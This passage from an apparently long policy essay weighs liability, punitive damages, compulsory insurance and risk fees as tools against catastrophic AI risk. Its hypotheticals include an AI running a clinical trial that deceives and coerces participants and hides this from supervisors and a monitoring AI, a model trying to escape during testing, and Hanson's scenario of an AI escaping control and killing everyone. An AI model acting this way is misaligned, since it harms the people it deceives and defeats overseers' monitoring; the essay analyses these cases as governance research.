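Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court narrowed the conditions under which a parent company must pay to clean up pollution from an insolvent subsidiary. Before the ruling, courts in some parts of the country held parents liable if they controlled a subsidiary or could control it. Afterward, parents were liable only if they directly operated the polluting site. Courts elsewhere had already used a narrow rule, so plants in those areas served as a comparison group.

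The study covered 6,953 parent companies. Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Where parents gained protection, toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% over five years. Plants also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment didn't change measurably, so the plants seem to have taken less care rather than produced more.

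The increase was concentrated in financially weaker subsidiaries, in plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, and in companies where executives' pay rewarded share-price volatility. These patterns fit the theory that companies and executives with less to lose take more risks. But Akey and Appel also cite studies that found no such risk-taking among financially distressed companies, so gambling for resurrection is a danger but not a certainty.

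*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a 2008 court ruling that extended liability by making it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy. The ruling gave lenders a reason to press companies for cleaner operations, and companies near bankruptcy reduced their emissions of the chemicals concerned.

Companies can also avoid liability by moving dangerous work to businesses that have little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that could cause disease many years after exposure. The long delay gives a company time to separate its assets from the danger. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations into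 risky sectors. This suggests that larger companies were handing hazardous tasks to smaller ones, but small firms can enter an industry for other reasons.

More recently, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as before, but their owners are less likely to seal them at the end of the wells' lives.

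A large AI company could use the same method by putting its most dangerous models in a subsidiary with few assets. These studies are weaker evidence of how Google would respond to the threat of a trillion-dollar judgment, because they concern much smaller harms and, in Texas, much smaller companies.

### Fines, inspections and orders to stop work

Regulators that demand money after a disaster, like victims, can't collect more than the company can pay. Akey and Appel give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which claimed $4.8 billion in clean-up costs from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

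A fine for skipping a precaution can be much smaller than the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors catch half of the developers that skip the $200 million programme. A fine of just over $400 million would make skipping it unprofitable, so even a developer with $500 million would have reason to comply. The fine would also influence a developer that thought a catastrophe was almost impossible, as long as it believed that inspectors might visit. But it would have little effect on a developer that had less than $400 million or already expected to go bankrupt.

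A regulator that can inspect developers and stop their work avoids this limit. If it can block a release until the developer completes its tests, the developer must complete them whether or not it could pay for the harm. Shavell similarly concludes that safety regulation helps most directly when companies must take precautions before starting an activity. The regulator still has to know which precautions to require and be able to enforce its orders.

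Shavell also warns that safety rules don't stop companies from engaging in too much risky activity, because a company that follows the rules doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for that risk in advance, and punitive damages after smaller accidents could also raise the expected cost of the activity.

Another option is to let only companies with enough assets do the work, but Shavell notes that this can exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm. In the AI example, the expected harm after the programme is $500 million. A company with $1 billion in assets could cover that, but a rule requiring $50 billion would exclude it.

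Shavell suggests two ways to deter those behind a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Courts can hold parent companies liable, which works if the parents have assets and can control the risky work. The law can also threaten executives with prison, although punishment burdens society, and an executive who doesn't believe in the danger may not fear prosecution either.

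## Can damages for smaller accidents stand in for damages that could never be paid?

No court can collect the full cost of a catastrophe from a developer bankrupted by it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting the money earlier, after smaller accidents that the developer can pay for. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which they award in addition to compensation in order to punish or deter.

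The plan targets uninsurable harm, meaning harm so large that in practice no insurer or developer could pay compensation for it and no court could collect it. In Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the current limit of insurance policies at around $10 billion, roughly enough for 1,000 deaths. His paper used a limit of $1 trillion, but in practice he would start low and raise the limit for any developer that proved it could insure for more.

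### From a small accident to a large award

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug then injures the participants, who sue. Weil regards this as a near miss, an event that caused limited harm but could have gone much worse. The people who deployed the system presumably thought it was safe, and they could not have known that the harm would be so limited if it failed.

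In the essay that puts liability at the centre of AI governance, Weil gives a hypothetical example. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the court awards $10 million in compensation. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was therefore $2 billion, which the court adds as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant. In a 2024 paper, Weil suggests sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

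Such awards would also give a developer a reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a choice between a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. After a near miss, punitive damages would be $10 billion for the first and $50 billion for the second.

### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for S, the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

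S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

| Term | Meaning | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct | $2 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's own compensation | $100,000 |
| CT | Total expected harm of the payable kind | $10 million |
| EP | How strongly preventing this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk | Equal to EA |
| EA | The average of that figure across all payable harms | Equal to EP |

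EP and EA are elasticities, which compare one percentage change with another. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose a model causes two kinds of accident with equal expected harm. It deceives some patients and misreads the handwriting of others. The first kind of accident has an elasticity of 1 and the second has an elasticity of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the deceived patients receive five-sixths of the punitive damages and the others receive one-sixth. Weighting the damages by elasticity changes who receives the money but not the total. It is meant to make the developer pay most for the accidents that have most in common with a catastrophe.

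### When the warning accident is unlikely

Weil defines CT as expected harm, which depends on how likely an accident was. But he also suggests that a jury could measure the harm the system actually did. The two methods give very different awards when the accident was unlikely.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths would cost $1 quadrillion and the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a related accident that does $10 million of harm. The expected harm from that accident is $100,000, a hundredth of the actual harm, so the formula gives punitive damages of $100 billion. The developer has a 1% chance of paying this, so its expected payment is $1 billion, as Weil intends. If the jury used the actual harm instead of the expected harm, the award would be $1 billion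 and the expected payment only $10 million. The $2 billion award in the clinical trial is also too small, unless the accident was certain to happen.

The correct award may be more than the developer owns. The table shows what a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay, leaving compensation aside.

| Chance of a payable accident | Award needed | Amount the developer can pay | Expected payment |
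|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 2% | $50 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $50 billion | $500 million |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 million |

If the chance of a smaller accident is below 2%, the judgment-proof problem returns, but the plan still deters far more than waiting to impose damages after the catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 billion gives the developer an expected loss of just $50,000. A 1% chance of losing the same sum gives an expected loss of $500 million, which is 10,000 times as much.

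Setting damages at $10 million per life would itself require a change in the law. Weil told AXRP that in almost every American state, a lawsuit over a death covers losses to the survivors but not the value of the life to the person who died. Applied literally, this rule would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doubts that courts would reach that result, but he wants legislatures to amend the statutes.

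### Would near misses come first?

The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed a similar scheme before Weil, argues in *Foom Liability* that near misses should be common. He considers a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. This requires so many things to go wrong that there are probably many more scenarios in which only some of them do. For example, the system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape without being capable enough to do much damage.

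Filan suggested a case where this reasoning could fail. A very capable system might either behave well or do serious harm without getting caught, with no small accident in between. Weil replied that such a system might still attempt a takeover too early, or might care only about a narrow goal and not mind being discovered afterwards. He added that the plan needs only a high probability of one near miss per system before a catastrophe. If developers expected to pay and took enough care, courts might never award damages. But he conceded that some kinds of catastrophe may have no related near misses.

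Deliberate misuse could cause a catastrophe without any smaller accident first. A terrorist group might use an obedient model to design a pathogen and succeed at its first attempt. If the police stopped the group in time, there might be no injured person who could sue. The same is true when a model tries to escape during a test and engineers stop it before it does any damage. Weil's plan covers only near misses that hurt someone, and those may be a small share of all near misses.

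### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

To estimate N, Weil would have experts test the model for particular routes to catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow a route, and another the chance that it would if it could. If each chance were one in a thousand, the combined risk would be one in a million. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they tested gives a minimum for N, because the experts may have missed others.

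The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person could have seen it when the developer trained or deployed the model. The accident can suggest which routes to harm are worth investigating, but Weil says it should not change their estimated probability, since nobody knew about the accident at the time.

This rule weakens Weil's argument that juries are better informed than regulators. If a jury has to ignore what the accident revealed when estimating the probabilities, it loses much of that advantage. Weil replied to AXRP that the way a system failed can still reveal what its developer knew or should have known.

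Regulators have to estimate risk too, as Weil points out, but a rougher estimate is often enough. A $200 million testing programme that halves the risk is worthwhile whenever the expected harm exceeds $400 million. A regulator would therefore order it whether the expected harm was $1 billion or $10 billion, but a punitive award would be ten times larger at the higher estimate.

Weil is not worried by inconsistent juries as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This reasoning holds only if developers can pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $60 billion, but half of juries award $20 billion and the other half award $100 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $60 billion would pay only $40 billion on average.

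### Preventing the warning but not the catastrophe

Weil acknowledges that a developer could also avoid punitive damages by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, it might train its model never to deceive patients but leave in place a tendency to deceive people in pursuit of larger goals.

His formula offers some protection if CT is expected harm. Suppose the developer in the example with $1 billion of uninsurable risk cuts the chance of a payable accident from 10% to 5%. The award doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, so the expected payment is still $1 billion. Halving the uninsurable risk would save the developer $500 million, even if payable accidents remained just as likely. If juries used actual harm instead, the award would stay at $1 billion, and halving the chance of a payable accident would save as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe.

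The protection fails in two situations. First, when the correct award exceeds the developer's assets, making accidents rarer again reduces the expected payment, as the lower rows of the table show. Second, a developer that eliminates payable accidents altogether owes no punitive damages, whatever risk of catastrophe remains.

The elasticities are meant to shift punitive damages towards accidents that are hard to prevent without also making a catastrophe less likely. But if a model causes no such accidents, courts would have no suitable case in which to award these damages against the developer.

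In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) reach a related result in a formal model of products, such as self-driving cars, that can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm too large for full liability. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society, because it discourages them from giving AI too much autonomy. With a well-designed rule, companies also do the right amount of research to reduce AI's risks in general, but no liability rule is fully efficient when the research targets only extreme risk. A later version of the paper adds that regulations limiting extreme risk can perform better.

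Weil's formula would in principle reward targeted research, because N falls when the risk of catastrophe falls. The developer would still have to convince a jury that the research had reduced that risk.

### Recklessness and the Constitution

American courts award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer might meet this test if it released its model despite knowing of a highly significant risk of clearly harmful behaviour. A developer that took ordinary care and ran a one-in-a-million risk probably would not meet it.

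Weil argues that the requirement doesn't fit the purpose of punitive damages, which he thinks is to add deterrence where compensation alone provides too little. The economists Polinsky and Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should offset an injurer's chance of escaping liability, but courts have not adopted that approach. Weil does not expect courts to follow his advice either.

The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits the size of punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down an award of $2 million for $4,000 of harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid, though it left room for exceptions when especially bad conduct causes little economic loss. The award in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times the compensation, and a $100 billion award for a $10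 million accident would be 10,000 times the compensation.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), an older decision, is more favourable to Weil. The Court upheld a $10 million award for $19,000 of harm, and the main opinion considered how much damage the defendant's scheme could have done if it had succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the case. Almost all the expected harm in Weil's plan would fall on such people. Even a plaintiff who was certain to be among the 100 million dead if the catastrophe happened faced only a one-in-a-million chance of it. With a life valued at $10 million, that plaintiff's expected loss is $10.

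Weil suggests that a statute could ease the constitutional problem by setting out in advance what developers might owe. That would help with the concern about fair notice in *BMW v. Gore*. It would be less useful against *Philip Morris*, because a legislature can't authorise a punishment that the Constitution forbids.

A statute may also be hard to pass. Weil notes that legislatures almost always make it harder to sue when they reform tort law. He would be more hopeful if politicians were considering bans on advanced AI, because making developers pay for the risks they create would then look moderate. Even the Future of Life Institute's model bill has no penalty for near misses.

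Weil has kept punitive damages in his plan. He was due to present them alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance in a February 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Ramakrishnan cites the latest version of the paper as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027.

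### Hanson's checklist

Hanson wanted a policy that would work reasonably well whether the danger from AI was large or small, so his formula doesn't require anyone to estimate the risk. A developer would be strictly liable for damages of

D = (M + H) × F^n

Here H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are constants that policymakers choose, with M above zero and F above one. The exponent n is the number of conditions, from a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. Seven of the conditions are that the AI system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

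Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. The AI system in the clinical trial acted as an agent and deceived people, and suppose it could also do a wide range of tasks. If it caused $10 million of harm, its developer would owe $540 million. If the jury also found that the owners had been negligent in monitoring it, the developer would owe $1.62 billion. In a case that met all eight conditions, the developer would owe about $131 billion.

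Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary, that it weights all the conditions equally, and that many of them are matters of degree. A jury would still have a lot of discretion. In the clinical trial, for example, one yes-or-no finding triples the damages. The conditions also fit some catastrophes badly. If a terrorist used an obedient model to make a pathogen that injured a few people, the case might meet only one or two of them, even if the pathogen could have killed millions.

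However, a checklist would make awards easier to predict. Weil told AXRP that a legislature could write a formula into law if researchers found one that tracked the risk well enough.

### Taxing the risk or fining the near miss

A government could instead tax developers for risk before anything goes wrong. For the model with $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm, the tax would be $1 billion, due on release. That is a hundredth of the punitive award needed when the related accident has a 1% chance of happening, so many more developers could afford it. The tax would also work if no near miss ever occurred, and nobody would have to prove recklessness.

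Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, objects that the risk from AI is harder to measure than pollution. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, depending on how carefully their developers made them. A tax on size would give a developer no reason to do more safety research.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal in which AI companies would together cover damages that one of them could not pay. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. These figures are easy to collect but are poor measures of the company's precautions.

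A better tax would use the same safety tests that Weil wants to show to juries. He doubts anyone can measure risk well enough before release, and says a government able to do so could simply decide whether to allow the model. But under his own method, juries would estimate the risk from what the developer could have known before release. Tests good enough to support a $100 billion award should also support a $1 billion tax.

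Fines for near misses would fall between a tax and punitive damages. A regulator could fine a developer whose model tried to escape during a test, even if no one was hurt. Because more events would count, each fine could be smaller. If the chance of a detectable near miss was 20% rather than 1%, a $5 billion fine would have the same expected cost as a $100 billion punitive award. The legislature could authorize these fines without requiring proof of recklessness, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

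But a harmless near miss leaves no victim to report it, and often the developer's own staff would be the only witnesses. The regulator would need to place inspectors inside the company or require it to report near misses, with a penalty for concealment large enough to outweigh the $5 billion the developer would save by hiding one.

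## Can compulsory insurance turn a distant disaster into a present cost?

Compulsory liability insurance would give private insurers a reason to inspect AI developers. A developer could not train or release a frontier model until an insurer had agreed to pay claims against the developer, up to a set limit. The insurer would lose its own money in a disaster, so it would want to know how dangerous the model was before selling the policy.

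The insurer's money would add to what victims could collect, and the premium would make the developer pay for part of the risk in advance. In the earlier example, a developer with $15 billion skips the $200 million tests under strict liability, because halving the 2% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe saves it only $150 million in expected liability. If the law requires it to carry $10 billion of insurance, priced at the insurer's expected payout, the premium is $200 million without the tests and $100 million with them. The developer then runs the tests, because the lower premium brings its total saving to $250 million, more than the tests cost.

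This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has run the tests. If the insurer charged $200 million either way, the developer would again save only $150 million. The developer would also have less reason to prevent smaller accidents, since the insurer would pay the whole bill for one costing $10 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. Boomhower's study of Texas bonds suggests that compulsory cover can still work for familiar risks.

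Trout argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that a premium can also correct a developer's optimism, because it depends on someone else's estimate of the danger. A start-up that expects to fail before any court judgment would still have to pay its premium now.

Insurance can't replace liability, because a liability policy pays only what the developer legally owes. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a Californian policy group that had suggested insurance might work alone. The type of liability also matters, because an insurer can reduce claims either by making its customers safer or by helping them win lawsuits. Trout thinks strict liability suits insurance better because it leaves less to argue about in court.

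### What insurers would need

Insurers have reduced harm in some industries and failed to do so in others. Trout uses these cases to identify the conditions under which insurers succeed, and frontier AI meets few of them without help from legislators.

Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims. There are hardly any such records for AI catastrophes, and new ones would soon be out of date. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Insurers can instead model how a disaster would unfold, as they do for hurricanes. In Trout's case studies, insurers did fairly well at pricing the dangers they had recognised but missed the others badly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and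 the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers, which model pandemics, coped with COVID-19, but insurers that covered lost business income took heavy losses from the lockdowns. A mandate that named particular AI disasters would at least make insurers study them.

Insurance also works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' claims. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one flaw could harm thousands of insured businesses at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this concentration the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. A mandate on developers would create a different problem because it would cover so few policyholders. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, one $2 billion claim would use up two years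 of premiums.

Expertise is scarce as well, since most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. An insurer that can't price a developer's risk precisely can still refuse cover unless the developer takes certain precautions. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could also borrow engineers from the developers it insures.

Competition can make insurers less effective at reducing risk. They may cut prices to win customers, or skip intrusive inspections that would drive customers away. If one insurer pays for safety research, its rivals benefit too. Trout therefore prefers one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. The largest developers could escape outside scrutiny by using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would forbid this, because a captive would do little to correct its parent's judgment.

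The last condition is a high enough coverage limit. Trout estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion, spread over several policies, but frontier AI companies could get far less. After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might cover catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, charging 6% to 10% of the limit, and that hardly any would go much beyond $500 million.

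Trout proposes requiring only a few leading developers to carry insurance, and only for named catastrophes, with coverage limits of $2 billion or more. Legislators would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't.

But a $2 billion limit is small compared with a $50 billion catastrophe. At a fair price, the tests in the example would cut the premium from $40 million to $20 million. That saving would change the decision only for a developer with between $18 billion and $20 billion in assets. Insurers worried about the risk could provide a stronger incentive. If they charged 10% of the limit, or $200 million, and halved the price for a developer that ran the tests, the saving would be $100 million.

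An insurer could also insist on the tests. A mutual might hesitate, though, because its members would each spend $200 million to save $20 million in expected claims. They would need another motive of the kind Trout relies on, such as fear for their own assets or for the industry's reputation. The largest AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment themselves, so Trout's case for a mandate rests more on overconfidence, the race for market share and the harm that one company's accident would do to all of them.

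### How America insures nuclear power

Nuclear power is the main precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. American utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act makes plant owners carry insurance and caps what they owe the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects the plants, gives the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

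| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million for each site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, after an accident at any of them | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Anything above | Nobody in advance | Congress decides after the accident |

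The layers add up to more than $16 billion, which is the limit of the industry's liability. If the harm is greater, Congress must "thoroughly review" the accident and consider what else to do, according to U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*.

The Act also channels liability to the operator, whose insurance pays even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, and a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the first-layer cover. Victims therefore know where to claim, and insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk behind one policy.

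Trout would give frontier developers the same combination of strict, exclusive and capped liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. But because liability would be exclusive, a utility that recklessly gave a model control of its power grid would owe nothing to the victims of a resulting blackout, even if it could have prevented the blackout more cheaply than the developer. Under nuclear law, operators have to pay for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems.

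The cap works as a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of harm, the industry would pay about $16 billion and the other $84 billion would fall on victims or taxpayers. The size of the subsidy depends on the chance of such an accident, which nobody knows well. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the uncovered risk is worth $840,000 per reactor annually, not far below the average annual premium of $1.1 million for a site with one reactor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.4 million.

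Trout defends a liability cap for AI because companies can't pay more than they own anyway. A cap well above their assets, backed by compulsory insurance, would be an improvement. Trout also doubts that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would only make them scale back their work. But developers should scale back an activity when its expected harm exceeds its benefits, so a cap that keeps premiums affordable can also keep too much risky work going.

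### How much did liability do for nuclear safety?

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those that do badly. Its ratings broadly agree with the NRC's reports. Trout also cites a 1981 study of insurance premiums, which inferred that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the government estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. But the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed, since they add a margin for uncertainty to their premiums.

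A second insurer, the mutual Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case that Trout takes from Joseph Rees's history of the institute, a utility ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

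Liability probably explains only a modest part of this oversight. A premium of $1.1 million is a minor expense for a nuclear plant, so even doubling it would give the owner little reason to spend more on safety. The second layer also charges careful and careless owners alike. The owner of a single reactor that melted down would owe at most about $166 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor in the pool and far less than the cost of losing the plant.

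Three Mile Island cost the insurance pools only about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. The industry was more afraid of losing public support and facing much stricter rules. Trout attributes the success of the institute's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of regulation. The institute's warnings to the utility carried weight partly because the NRC could close the plant.

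Every American nuclear plant has had both insurance and a regulator, so nobody can measure exactly what each contributed. The history supports adding insurers and a mutual to a strong regulator, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform without one. AI developers may also cooperate less than the utilities did. Most utilities served separate regions, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and may not want to show one another their mistakes.

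### Cyber insurance as a warning

Insurance against hacking resembles AI insurance more closely, and its record is weaker. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that in more than two decades cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' risks.

Cyber insurers lacked data from the beginning, because companies rarely had to report attacks other than thefts of personal data. Hackers also kept changing their methods. Claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, so insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.

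Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on questionnaires, which can show whether a company uses encryption but not whether the encryption is set up properly. More thorough assessments risked driving customers to a competitor. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a customer that improved its security often paid no less.

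After a cyberattack, the lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped someone sue the customer. This protected the customer in court but kept insurers from learning which safeguards worked. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to be at least as bad for AI. They would start with laws requiring companies to report risks and incidents, which would also give insurers data.

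Others judge the record more favorably. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, standard in the 2010s. Trout and colleagues note that some cyber insurers do far better than others. In 2020, the share of premiums paid out in claims differed by 74 percentage points between the best and worst quarters of the large insurers they examined, up from 53 points a year earlier. They also cite a German survey in which losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies and by 250% across the economy.

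This evidence does not show that insurers made their customers safer. An insurer can pay out little because it chose careful customers or charged high prices. The insured German companies may have had better security to begin with. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such wide gaps, but choosing careful customers could explain much of the gaps even if no one became more careful.

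Cyber insurers have been better at pricing their risks as a whole. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 cost them about $3 billion, yet they paid out only 32% of that year's premiums in claims. Trout notes that premiums based on an AI developer's size could discourage it from doing too much risky work. But those premiums would not reward the developer for running the $200 million tests.

### What insurers will cover now

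Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" cover, meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers charge nothing extra for this risk, so the cover gives nobody a reason to be careful.

Insurers are now removing coverage for AI damage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has issued exclusions for generative AI, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage, according to a report in The Information cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

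A smaller group of insurers sells cover written for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured against AI models losing accuracy over time. Armilla, a start-up backed by part of the Lloyd's of London market, launched a policy in April 2025 that covers false statements by AI systems, and the cyber insurer Coalition covers deepfakes. Leung and colleagues found 14 such products when they compared 55 AI threats with what insurers publicly offer. They relied mostly on marketing material and public filings, so the contracts may cover less.

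These products cover ordinary business losses. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover the grid blackout described at the start. Frontier developers don't publish how much insurance they hold, but given these exclusions, it would probably pay little after a catastrophe.

Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers or brokers, believe that policies worth billions are possible by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. Businesses that use AI would then have no cover for the failures that frontier developers are best placed to prevent, which would make it more important to require the developers themselves to carry insurance.

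### When no private insurer is big enough

Investors could supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators might require these bonds as a condition of a licence. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose their money. The funds would remain available even if the developer went bankrupt, but somebody would still have to define the catastrophe precisely enough to determine when the bond pays out.

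For larger disasters, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for it. Governments already carry this risk, because they can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a disaster. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power, based on the estimated risk.

In the $50 billion example, suppose private insurers covered the first $20 billion and the government covered the remaining $30 billion. At fair prices, the $200 million tests would cut the private premium from $400 million to $200 million and the government's fee from $600 million to $300 million. The developer would save $500 million on the two, equal to the reduction in expected harm. This would hold however few assets the developer had, provided it could pay the premium and fee. Because the developer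 pays in advance, the fee would encourage testing even against a disaster that left nobody to compensate, though Trout recognises that in that case the fee is a tax on risk.

Existing government schemes are poor models for such a fee. The government used to charge nuclear plants for its cover in proportion to their maximum power output. An owner could pay less by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely. A fee based only on computing power would have the same fault. In the example, testing would not reduce the developer's government fee, and the $200 million saving on its private premium would only just cover the cost of testing.

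Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10% of the group to put the risk of some disaster above 1%, but 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. An expert who thinks most of the others are being honest, and who has no other interest in the result, can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

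Developers, however, benefit from a low estimate because it reduces their fees. Trout suggests recruiting mostly independent experts and ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer could still gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if the experts all misunderstand the risk in the same way, the fee will be wrong.

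Political pressure could also push the fee below the level the risk justifies, because developers would lobby for a discount whose cost might not appear for decades. Underpriced public cover would then encourage the activity it was meant to restrain. A fee set too high could stop useful models, but legislators could lower it much more easily than they could undo a catastrophe. Trout proposes spending the fees on safety research, with the government adding most to projects that several developers had chosen to support. This research could benefit the public even if the fees were too crude to reward each developer's precautions.

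## Could victims of an AI catastrophe win in court, and what would new statutes change?

American tort law gives victims of an AI-assisted attack a plausible claim against the model's developer, but courts have had almost no chance to test such a claim. In the earlier grid example, an attacker used a model to cause a four-day blackout after the model's developer skipped $20 million of tests that would have halved the 2% risk. Suppose the blackout shut off a patient's home ventilator, the patient died, and the family is suing the developer for negligence. They must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

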